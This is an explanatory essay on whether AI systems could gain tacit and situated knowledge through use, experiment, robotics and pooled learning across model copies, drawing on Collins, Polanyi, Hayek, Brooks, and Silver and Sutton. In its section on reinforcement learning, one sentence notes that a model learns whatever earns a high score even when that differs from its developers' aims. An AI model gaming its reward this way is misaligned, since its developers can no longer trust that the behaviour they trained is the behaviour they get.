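# How AI systems could acquire tacit and situated knowledge through use, experiment and physical practice

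## What tacit and situated knowledge is, and why text leaves it out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Situated knowledge is tied to a particular place, time, machine, team or organisation. Nearly all skilled work draws on both. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns mostly from recorded text, so it may lack what skilled people never recorded. It might gain that knowledge roughly as people do, through use, trial and error and physical practice. Researchers disagree about how much of it machines can gain this way, and how fast.

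### The TEA laser

The standard example comes from physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how the skill of building one spread. In the summer of 1971 he located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed their members in depth. He later interviewed members of the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

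Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several people had tried and the literature was considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped involved somebody going to work at the other laboratory for a long stay. Go-betweens were no help unless they had built a laser themselves. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

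Some of the information was missing simply because the laboratories competed with each other. A common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove you had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else repeat it.

Other gaps were harder to close, because the people with working lasers did not know why their lasers worked. Collins retold one example decades later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, and a builder working from a circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. The lead to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Builders who had visited a working laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor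 up close to the electrode.

The electrodes caused the opposite trouble. The source laboratory passed on equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. An experienced builder's knowledge therefore includes a sense of which details don't matter.

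Personal contact did not guarantee success. Builders often came home from a visit, failed, and went back or telephoned again, and one group gave up after making what looked like an exact copy of a working laser. But contact did let builders copy details that nobody had identified as important. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's later work, reasonably objects that if nobody knew the length of the lead mattered, it is odd to call it knowledge. Perhaps the laboratories were partly just passing on an arrangement that worked, which a newcomer could reproduce without anyone understanding it. That would be mildly encouraging for machines, since copying what works doesn't require anyone to explain it.

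Collins accepted that a laboratory working only from publications could, in principle, reinvent the device. He also conceded that his field suited his thesis unusually well, because it was new and experimental and few people in it had learned the craft as students. But he describes a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Russian scientists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and Western scientists did not manage to repeat the measurements until the summer of 1999, some twenty years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western groups. When a member of the Russian team came to work in a Glasgow laboratory, the group there succeeded after about a week of working together, according to a passage by Collins quoted in Commoncog's blog post *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*.

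### Polanyi and Hayek

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, and his slogan for it was that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from riding a bicycle. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot say how, and may hold a quite mistaken theory of it while riding perfectly well. Polanyi even supplied the rule. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider steers into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius r that follows

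r ∝ v²/α

Cyclists conform to this without having heard of it, and learning the formula keeps nobody upright.

Polanyi extended the point from bodily skill to perception and judgement. People recognise a face among thousands without being able to list the features they go by. Medical students read the symptoms of diseases in textbooks, but Polanyi thought this knowledge was useless to them until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He argued that people can teach what they cannot fully put into words, but only because the pupil makes an effort to carry out the instruction and, in doing so, discovers something the teacher could not say.

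This claim is weaker than it may first appear, because "cannot tell" describes only the person who has the skill. It leaves open whether another person or an instrument could find out what that person is doing. Polanyi accepted that a motion study could identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, though he thought such studies were always incomplete.

Situated knowledge has a separate origin, in economics. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argued that economists had forgotten a kind of knowledge that isn't scientific, the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing that a machine is half idle, or that surplus stock could cover an interruption in supply. A shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers makes his living from such knowledge, as does an estate agent, who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities.

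Most situated knowledge is easy to put into words. A foreman can say in one sentence that the second lathe is free until Thursday. But such facts are scattered among thousands of people, go out of date quickly, and seldom interest anyone elsewhere enough to be worth writing down. Hayek added that statistics cannot convey them, because a statistician has to group items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions, using prices to learn about the rest of the economy. A model trained on a huge general archive is in some ways like Hayek's central planner, because it may have a great deal of information about lathes in general but none about the foreman's second lathe.

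### Collins's three kinds

Forty years after he began his work on lasers, Collins decided that he had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for several different things. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it tacit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. It could all be written down, at least a bit at a time. Collins later judged that much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. The short lead is an example, because once somebody has noticed that its length matters, they can explain it in one sentence.

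Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. People acquire it by practice because of how their nerves and muscles work.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people gain it by taking part in the community's life. Collins's example is riding a bicycle through traffic. The rider has to catch a driver's eye in a way that secures safe passage without inviting an unwanted response, and the conventions in Amsterdam differ from those in Delhi or Beijing.

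Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can both be made explicit in principle, and he counts building a machine that does the job as one way of making it explicit. A robot with fast enough reactions might well balance a bicycle by Polanyi's formula. But he says collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present understanding leads there. He denies that this is a prophecy, and allows that somebody may one day explain social life scientifically and so open it to machines.

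A single job usually involves all three kinds, which makes it hard to sort whole occupations into those a machine can learn and those it can't. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machinery can take over much of the baker's work, but it can less easily judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that judgement depends on a standard shared by the people who make and eat the bread.

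Philosophers have complained that this scheme concerns tasks more than knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that a typing machine reveals nothing about what a human typist knows. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of knowledge, but tasks are the right focus when the question is what machines will be able to do. Some writers also use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises that definition as a matter of how a system's internal states are organised and what they cause. A model could have tacit knowledge in this sense and still be unable to get a TEA laser to fire.

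### What recorded text keeps and what it misses

Relational knowledge is the kind of tacit knowledge most likely to be written down. People who write manuals leave out what seems obvious to them, and readers often start forum threads when an omission has caused them trouble. Medical case reports describe patients who did not fit the textbook, and maintenance logs and software bug trackers record what broke and what fixed it. A model trained on a vast amount of this material can learn much that no manual contains. If the laser builders of 1971 had been comparing notes on a public forum, advice about the lead might well have appeared there before long.

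Researchers also write more down as their field matures. By the time Collins published his study, one journal article on the TEA laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When members of an American laboratory set out to follow it, they first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call they changed the electrode material.

Text can contain know-how that its writers could not have explained, provided it records what they did. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. They used 700 real exchanges between tutors and young pupils, each ending in a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. An earlier team had interviewed expert tutors and condensed their account of their reasoning into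 three steps. Cho and colleagues instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, infer the experts' decision steps from example conversations. They then compared the replies that GPT-4o and people with no experience of tutoring mathematics gave under different sets of guidance. The final sample had 456 people, including a group that got no guidance.

Both the novices and GPT-4o wrote better replies when they used the steps the model drew from the conversations than when they used the experts' own account. This is direct evidence for Polanyi's slogan, and it suggests that a transcript of experts at work can be more useful than an interview with them. But the replies were better only by a narrow measure. GPT-4o scored them for how useful, caring and human they sounded, and experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 as a check. Nobody measured whether a child learned more arithmetic. Tutoring by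 text message also suits this method unusually well, because the whole performance already consists of words.

In other work, much of the performance leaves no such trace. An archive can't contain a variable that everyone overlooked, and nobody in the 1970s would have recorded the length of a lead they thought irrelevant. Nor does text capture the feel of a tool against the material. Firms keep their most useful records private, and people tend to publish successes, so a model's training text contains relatively little about the arrangements that failed before one worked. Conversation often goes unrecorded too, which matters especially at the front of a science. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that experts there settle what to take seriously largely by talking within small closed groups. Hayek's kind of knowledge also goes out of date, so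 even a complete archive of last year's shop floor would not show which lathe is free today.

### How a model learns, and how that differs from taking notes

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. In the main stage of its training on text, the model predicts the next fragment of a document, and the training software then adjusts each weight very slightly to make the actual fragment more probable. Over an enormous amount of text, these adjustments give the model fluent language and a great deal of factual knowledge. Nobody writes this knowledge in as rules or can simply read it off the weights afterwards.

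Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights using results instead of text. The model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward can come from a program that passes its tests, a person's rating, or a sensor in a robot's gripper that registers a firm hold on a cup. The method is relevant to tacit knowledge because no one needs to explain how to get the result. Like Polanyi's pupil, the model can discover through practice what no teacher could have told it. The method does need results that can be scored, and usually a great many attempts. The model also learns to do whatever earns a high score, which may differ from what its developers wanted.

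A model's weights normally stay fixed during everyday use. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in several steps and observes the results, therefore carries nothing over from one job to the next unless it keeps notes. Agent memory means the notes, rules or records that an agent stores and looks up later.

Notes and weight changes suit different kinds of knowledge. A note takes effect immediately, after a single experience, and a person can read, correct or delete it. "Keep the top lead short" works well as a note, and so does the news about the lathe. But a note has to state or record something, and the agent has to find it again at the right moment and know what to do with it. Polanyi's formula written on a card is a note about cycling, while the skill itself would have to be in the weights of the system that steers the bicycle. Changing weights is slower and the changes are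 harder to inspect, though weights can hold skills that nobody can state. Because weights are numbers, anyone who has them can also copy them exactly, so a lesson learned on one machine can go to thousands, which is not possible in human apprenticeship.

### Four ways of learning by doing

An AI system could gather unrecorded knowledge in four main ways. First, developers can train later versions of a model on records of very many people using it, correcting its mistakes and accepting or rejecting its suggestions. Second, an agent can learn by trial and error, carrying out tasks inside a particular organisation and observing results such as whether an invoice goes through or a customer complains. Third, robots can practise physical tasks, sometimes with a person steering them by remote control at first. Fourth, machines in an automated laboratory can run experiments while software uses the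 results to choose the next ones.

These routes could supply different parts of the missing knowledge. Users who correct a model provide relational knowledge, often without meaning to. An agent inside a firm is well placed to learn the firm's local facts, and robots are best placed to acquire somatic knowledge. Automated experiments could in principle reveal things that no human knows. They could show that a lead's length matters, for example, but only if someone had let the machine vary or measure it. Collective knowledge has no obvious route of its own. Widely used models and office agents deal with people all day, but whether that amounts to taking part in a community is disputed.

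How much of skilled work goes unrecorded, and how quickly machines can learn it, matters for dangerous uses of AI as well as beneficial ones. The British physicists of 1971 were competent and had the relevant literature, but those who relied on it alone built devices that looked like lasers and did not lase. An AI system with expert knowledge of every recorded field could fail in the same way in many of them. If the unrecorded part is large and slow to acquire, the system's breadth gives it much less practical power than exam results would suggest, but if machines can pick it up in weeks, the delay hardly matters. The sapphire measurements show how widely the time can vary, from about twenty years without the right contact to about a week with it.

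Views on whether and how quickly AI systems will acquire this knowledge fall broadly into three groups. On one view, some of it requires a body or membership of a community, and a machine that has neither will not acquire it however much data it collects. A more optimistic view is that machines will acquire it quickly by pooling their experience, because whatever one copy of a system learns, every copy can have. Others expect machines to learn it, but only as fast as materials, patients and organisations respond, which limits people too.

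## The view that some knowledge requires a body or a community

People who doubt that machines will acquire skilled knowledge usually rely on one of two arguments, which they often conflate. The first is that bodily skills such as steering and gripping come from long practice at moving and feeling, which a computer has not had. The second is that expert judgement often depends on standards that a community shares and that reading its publications doesn't teach. A machine could have perfect hands and still misjudge which loaves customers will accept, or talk to bakers all day and still be unable to knead.

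### Skill without rules

The classic argument that some knowledge requires a body comes from Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research from its early decades. He drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty and distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, though not because driving is too complicated.

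1. Driving depends on bodily skill, which is a matter of knowing how.
2. Nobody can set that skill out as explicit instructions.
3. A computer can do only what explicit instructions tell it to do.
4. So a computer cannot drive.

Polanyi's cyclist supports the second premise. The third was a fair description of most AI programs in 1972, when Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, because programmers then wrote the rules themselves. A modern neural network also runs on explicit instructions, but these only specify how to multiply and adjust numbers, and none of them has to be about traffic. The third premise is therefore false in the sense the argument depends on.

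Lowney points out that cars now drive themselves through traffic, which Collins had also argued computers would never do. Collins's reason was that driving in traffic requires collective knowledge, though "never" is Lowney's word and is stronger than Collins's own claim. Lowney says the two men were "not really" wrong. He thinks their mistake was to treat a skill as special only until a machine had it, which forced them to retreat each time a machine succeeded. In his view, a neural network resembles tacit knowing as Polanyi described it, because it combines many clues that mean little separately and its designers can't easily say what its inner layers are doing. A machine that drives may then have something like a tacit skill, and its success doesn't show that driving was a set of rules all along.

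This may be a good defence of Polanyi, but it no longer predicts what machines will be able to do. As a prediction of that, Dreyfus's argument was wrong about driving.

Collins might be able to answer this objection with a distinction of his that Collins and Thorne mention, between actions that a person can repeat with the same movements, such as a salute, and actions that have to change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Perhaps a car can get through traffic mostly by the first sort of action, keeping its distance and giving way, without the exchange of glances that human cyclists and drivers rely on. But if so, a task that looked thoroughly social needed much less social knowledge than an expert on the subject expected. It is hard to be confident about which other tasks will also need less than they seem to.

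### What a network can hold instead of rules

Budding gives a more exact account of what a network might have when it has no rules to consult. She uses a definition from Martin Davies, who was looking for something between looking up a stored statement, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and merely behaving in a way that fits a rule. The same behaviour may fit several rules. A network that tells cats from dogs could be going by the ears or by the pupils, and you can't tell which from its correct answers.

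Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge in between:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that share a meaning go through a common internal mechanism. One part of the network would deal with every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, instead of the network memorising each sentence separately.
- **Syntactic structure.** Those inputs also share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

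Davies thought that neural networks failed the last condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, which she argues is enough for the models to process them in the same way.

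Budding's evidence for the common mechanism is an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They altered a small part of its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new location in reworded sentences too, while most unrelated facts stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would have left the others unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or disturbed other facts. A later team also found that editing other places in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have found where the fact is stored.

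Her argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a computer must either follow explicit rules or have no knowledge at all. It is a much weaker answer to Collins, because the location of the Eiffel Tower is printed in guidebooks, and a model could store such facts in the way Davies required without having any sense of which physics papers to ignore. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* accommodates both positions. It includes a counterpart to Budding's notion in its own scheme and agrees with Collins and Thorne that collective tacit knowledge is held by communities.

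### Touch

A newer bodily argument has nothing to do with rules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, objects to a particular plan, which is to teach human-shaped robots to use their hands by training them on video of people using theirs. Two companies building such robots, Figure and Tesla, had recently announced versions of it. His argument can be put like this:

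1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered.
2. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
3. Video doesn't record touch, and nobody has a good way to capture, store and replay it.
4. So robots trained on video alone will not become as dexterous as people.

To support the first premise, Brooks describes how the data behind each of the three successes was prepared and says that touch has had no comparable preparation. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques engineers had developed to keep voices intelligible over telephone lines. Image systems restore the pixels to a grid and look for the same patterns at every position, a design inspired by studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models start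 from writing, which people invented to carry language across distance and time.

The evidence for the second premise includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks also cites a count of about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

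The match videos show that people who learned a task with touch depend on it. But a machine might learn the same task with quite different sensors, as one reader of the essay objected. Brooks accepted this and said he was arguing against using ordinary cameras alone. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, giving the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag to find one object among several. That example seems decisive for some tasks, because a camera that cannot see into the pocket has no information to learn from. It is less decisive for folding a towel, which robots can learn from demonstrations without a sense of touch, according to a colleague Brooks quotes with approval.

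The first premise is easier to doubt. Three successes are not many to generalise from, and one of them partly counts against Brooks. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the world to handle language well, and he admits that language models managed without it. A third reader asked why dexterity should be different, and pointed out that the internet supplied an enormous amount of text but has nothing comparable for dexterity. Another difference is that a written conversation contains everything the participants wrote to each other, whereas a video of someone tightening a screw doesn't record how hard they turned it.

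Brooks also objects to what the robots learn. Most current methods train a robot to choose each action directly from what it senses at that moment. People often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, so he thinks a robot would have to learn to do both. He expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. That estimate comes from his own rule of thumb about how long robotics takes, and his argument about touch doesn't establish it. He also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

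Even if every premise is true, it follows only that companies are collecting the wrong data. A robot already has a body, and engineers can give it more sensors. Brooks himself describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that fixes a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's while touch sensors record the contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. He considers this far short of human touch but better than video.

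### The paper that physicists ignored

Collins's social argument would apply even to a highly dexterous robot. If collective knowledge comes only from taking part in a community, a language model that has only the members' writings can imitate their published judgements but cannot make new ones as a member would.

The main example in Collins and Thorne comes from the physics of gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. The detectors, called interferometers, compare laser beams that travel down long tubes with the air pumped out. In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper arguing that such detectors could not detect the waves. The paper was by a physics professor and looked respectable. "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," one of the physicists said. The group still decided not to study it further, and Collins asked them why.

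The physicists told Collins that they had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of scientific achievement. They said that the journal and the paper drew on a narrow circle of authors who cited one another, and that something about the style was wrong. To them, the paper was a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause that physicists consider long dead. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention. By the end of a doctorate, a physicist in this field takes it for granted that the light needs a vacuum and that certain journals are worth reading.

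Collins and Thorne call these judgements almost entirely tacit. That seems too strong for about half the list, since a program with a good database could check the author's record, the standing of the journal and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne partly concede this, saying that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources. But they doubt that anyone could say how much self-citation is too much, and note that their own article cites Collins a great deal. They also argue that physicists would never accept a measure of prominence in the literature as a substitute for judgement, because it would exclude every radical idea at the start.

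Physicists sometimes make exceptions. They considered Joe Weber's claim that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed, and Collins and Thorne suggest that a respected name helps an odd idea get considered. Two of the physicists in the 2014 study volunteered that the author they were ignoring might conceivably be right. So knowing when to make an exception may be much harder than rejecting crank papers, which a machine could do from public records. But the study doesn't show how well physicists judge exceptions either, because it recorded how they decided about one paper. Collins and Thorne accept that experts sometimes get these decisions wrong.

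Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages between people who know each other from meeting face to face as part of the expert talk that models cannot access. Experts later write up some of this talk, as they did with the need for a short lead in the TEA laser. By then the community is discussing something new, so a model that learns from publications is always behind. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress consists of solving a great many set puzzles. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to frontier research in those fields.

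### Tests on language models

Collins and Thorne tested models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem rather than on the ignored paper, which they did not show to any model. In the original problem, a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the remaining one. The contestant should switch, because the first box has a one in three chance of containing the car and the remaining box therefore has a two in three chance.

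In the new version, the players were survivors of an apocalypse. Around the last week of April 2025, the researchers gave it to 20 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. All 20 recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Fourteen people answered the same question, and the researchers kept ten of their responses. All ten raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

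The contrast is striking but less clean than it looks. Two of the four discarded human replies were just "yes" and "no", and Collins and Thorne admit they may not have made it clear that they wanted an explanation. The test also has little to do with closed groups of experts. Many novels and films show that food matters more than cars when civilisation collapses, so the idea probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

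Collins and Thorne also give a better explanation, which they call overshadowing. People have written so much about the standard puzzle that the model gives the standard answer even when the question has changed slightly. They cite a similar case in which someone asked GPT-4o a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment where the cat was already dead when it was sealed in the box with a radioactive isotope. The model gave the cat a 50% chance of being alive.

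The researchers predicted that models would solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of publication, because people would have discussed it online or developers would have added a correction. They believe something similar happened with an earlier variant. When Colin Fraser told ChatGPT in 2023 that the doors were made of glass, it still gave the usual answer, but its later answers pointed out that the contestant could see the car. On this view, the model improved only by copying what people had learned.

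That explanation is hard to test because it can account for any later success. It also fits badly with one of Collins and Thorne's own observations. Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly, though probably no one had published that version. Collins and Thorne say that how it did this "remains a puzzle". Perhaps the model had learned something general about clues to where the car is. Finding out would require new puzzles for each generation of models, and the results from April 2025 are a poor guide to models released since.

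In a companion study, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up an impossible discovery for a physics journal. The detector LIGO had supposedly observed a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of ten. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that a black hole that heavy would produce a signal too low in frequency for LIGO to identify. Asked about another unusual signal, some models made suggestions that would seem bizarre to anyone who had worked with the detectors and knew, for instance, that a large interferometer cannot be turned to face a different way.

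These mistakes look more like an outsider's than the goat answers do. But the mass limit of a neutron star is in textbooks, so most models failed to use published information, and a lack of access to private conversation can't explain that failure. The prompt also presented the discovery as real and asked for a write-up, which did not encourage objections. The models did much better on mainstream questions. Two experts marked the unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 on five questions about the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and every mark was between 6 and 10 out of 10. Collins and colleagues expected such a difference, because mainstream answers dominate the internet.

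### Whether access would count as participation

According to Collins and Thorne, language models don't have access to the physicists' conversations because they make little use of speech and people don't include them in the meetings. Collins and Thorne expect the first obstacle to disappear soon, if it hasn't already. The second is a choice people make, and an organisation could already let an agent listen to its calls and read its message threads.

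Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to pick up their understanding, as Collins did over 45 years. Collins is not a physicist, but he has twice passed an Imitation Game (a version of the Turing test between humans) on the subject. So someone who has never practised the physics can learn much of what the community knows through talk, which is a further reason to keep the social argument separate from the bodily one.

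Yet they think even Collins can't judge fringe papers as the physicists do, because he never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the specialty. They conclude that learning from conversation takes "a structured exposure not a haphazard exposure", moving from the wider society to a discipline and then to a small group within it.

This standard excludes a human with decades of participation, so it can't be a requirement to be human. Developers could try to meet it by controlling which conversations a model learns from and in what order. Collins and Thorne say the technology has the potential to mimic human socialisation in this way, and they hope to see experiments on it.

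Participating in a community takes more than access to its conversations, which a microphone in the seminar room also has. A new doctoral student who says something foolish sees the others wince and is more careful the next week. After some months, the others start telling the student which results they privately distrust. An agent in a message thread can make remarks and get replies, and it can benefit from them later if it keeps notes or someone updates its weights. But it has less influence over whether people trust it, and they may say less when they know it is listening. Unlike a physicist, it also does not lose standing when it champions a bad paper. Whether it would learn less from a correction as a result is an open question, and Collins and Thorne offer no evidence on it.

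They do think feeding speech into models would be dangerous. Scientists control which ideas get a hearing by keeping expert groups fairly closed, and a model that learned from everybody's conversation would have no such protection. That is a good reason to choose the conversations carefully, but it is no reason to think a model could not learn from well-chosen ones.

### Cannot, or has not been allowed to

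Collins and Thorne write in their abstract that language models "cannot or do not currently access such discourse". Their evidence supports only the claim that models do not currently access it, because all the models they tested had learned mainly from written text. To show that a model cannot acquire a community's judgement, researchers would have to give it the opportunity and see it fail. An agent could spend a year or two in a research group's meetings and message threads, contributing and being corrected, with some means of retaining what it learned. The researchers would then ask it to sort new papers that nobody had yet discussed in writing, including a few odd ones that the group had decided to take seriously. They would compare its choices with those of a junior member and of an identical model that had only read the group's publications. If the agent did no better than the model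 that had only read, the stronger claim would start to look plausible.

Brooks makes only the weaker claim about touch, because he thinks robots might become dexterous with better data and better ideas about what to learn. Dreyfus's stronger claim about driving turned out to be wrong.

The weaker claim can still matter a great deal in practice. Research groups may keep AI systems out of their meetings for many years because of secrecy, distrust or dislike, and good instruments for recording touch may be slow to arrive. While these barriers remain, the systems will lack the knowledge, whether or not they could learn it.

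## The view that pooled machine experience closes the gap quickly

Some AI researchers and writers expect machines to pick up unrecorded knowledge very fast once they can learn from their own work. They argue that even a machine that learns more slowly than a person could come to know more if there were 10,000 copies of it and each copy could have whatever the others learned.

### Learning from results

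David Silver worked on game-playing programs at the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics and coding. They expect the next large gains to come from agents that learn by acting.

Silver and Sutton want agents to have a continuous stream of experience, as people do, in which an action today may bring a benefit a year later. Most language models instead start each job afresh. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. At present, an expert typically rates a model's proposal before anyone has tried it, so the model can't discover a good strategy that the expert undervalues.

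A grounded reward can still come from a person. In one of their examples, somebody eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty, rather than an expert predicting from the recipe that it will be. This suits tacit knowledge well, because people who eat the bread made by Collins's baker can tell an acceptable loaf from a bad one without being able to state the standard, and a machine could learn from their verdicts.

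Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by trying things and seeing what the checker accepted. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Practice clearly added a great deal to what people had recorded. Silver and Sutton admit that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered many games but didn't progress to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. They think this progress is now possible because newer agents can operate a computer much as a person does. They may be right, but AlphaProof isn't much evidence for it, because a proof checker gives a definite verdict on every attempt, which an employer or a patient rarely does.

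### Merging what the copies learn

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) says in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that AI systems able to learn on the job could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Silver and Sutton describe what a single agent could learn over a long time and do not discuss combining the experience of many.

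Suppose copies of one model had been building TEA lasers in the seven British laboratories of 1971. All seven work at once and run into different problems. One can't machine the electrodes accurately and finds that roughly filed ones work. Another happens to mount the capacitor close to the top electrode, and its laser fires. Every night, training software uses the records from all seven laboratories to adjust a single set of weights. Every copy starts work the next morning with the new weights, so none has to visit another laboratory to learn what was discovered there.

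The copies might learn something that no single laboratory could have found. A group whose laser worked had no reason to suspect that the length of the lead mattered. But records from several laboratories might show that the lasers with short leads fired and the others did not, if somebody had recorded the lengths.

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an earlier essay that Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, points out that people cannot copy skill from one brain to another, so teaching a person a job can take years or decades. A machinist's tenth apprentice may take as long to become good as the first did. When the machinist retires, whatever the apprentices have not picked up is lost. Patel suggests that top achievers in many fields may be getting older because it takes longer to reach the frontier of what others know. He imagines that in a firm staffed by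 AI, millions of copies would preserve and share all their tacit knowledge. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The contrast slightly overstates the machines' advantage. Apprentices also inherit some advantages, including better tools and teaching than their masters had. Machine skill can also be lost, because a set of weights works only in the network it belongs to. When developers move to a new design, they have to train the new model on the old records or use the old model to teach it. But they can do that once for all the copies, which is still a large advantage over training every apprentice separately.

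### Five hundred careers a year

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each work 2,000 hours a year, about as long as a full-time employee. Together they gather

10,000 × 2,000 = 20,000,000 hours a year

If a skilled person's career lasts 40,000 hours, copies of an AI system that together work 20 million hours a year would gain 500 careers' worth of experience each year. This helps most with rare events, because a fault that a technician meets once in a career would come up about 500 times a year across all the copies.

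The figure shrinks under less generous assumptions. If copies use nine in ten hours on cases that other copies have already handled, only 2 million hours are new, equivalent to 50 careers. If only a tenth of those hours produce a result clear enough to learn from, 200,000 hours remain, or five careers.

Models may also need more experience than people to learn the same thing. A commenter on a later essay by Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, supposes that a large group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, and expects the number of copies to make up for it. In this example, if all 20 million hours were useful, the agents would learn as much as a person does in 20,000 hours, which is ten times what one person works in a year. But with the reduced figure of 200,000 hours, they would learn only as much as a person does in 200 hours, or five weeks at work.

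These discounts are partly unfair, since human careers are also full of repetition and unclear results. Only the machines' extra waste should count against them, and there probably is some, because the copies repeat one another's cases as well as their own. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suggests that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If learning grew with the square root of that number, 100 times as many copies would learn ten times as much.

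### Models that do not yet learn on the job

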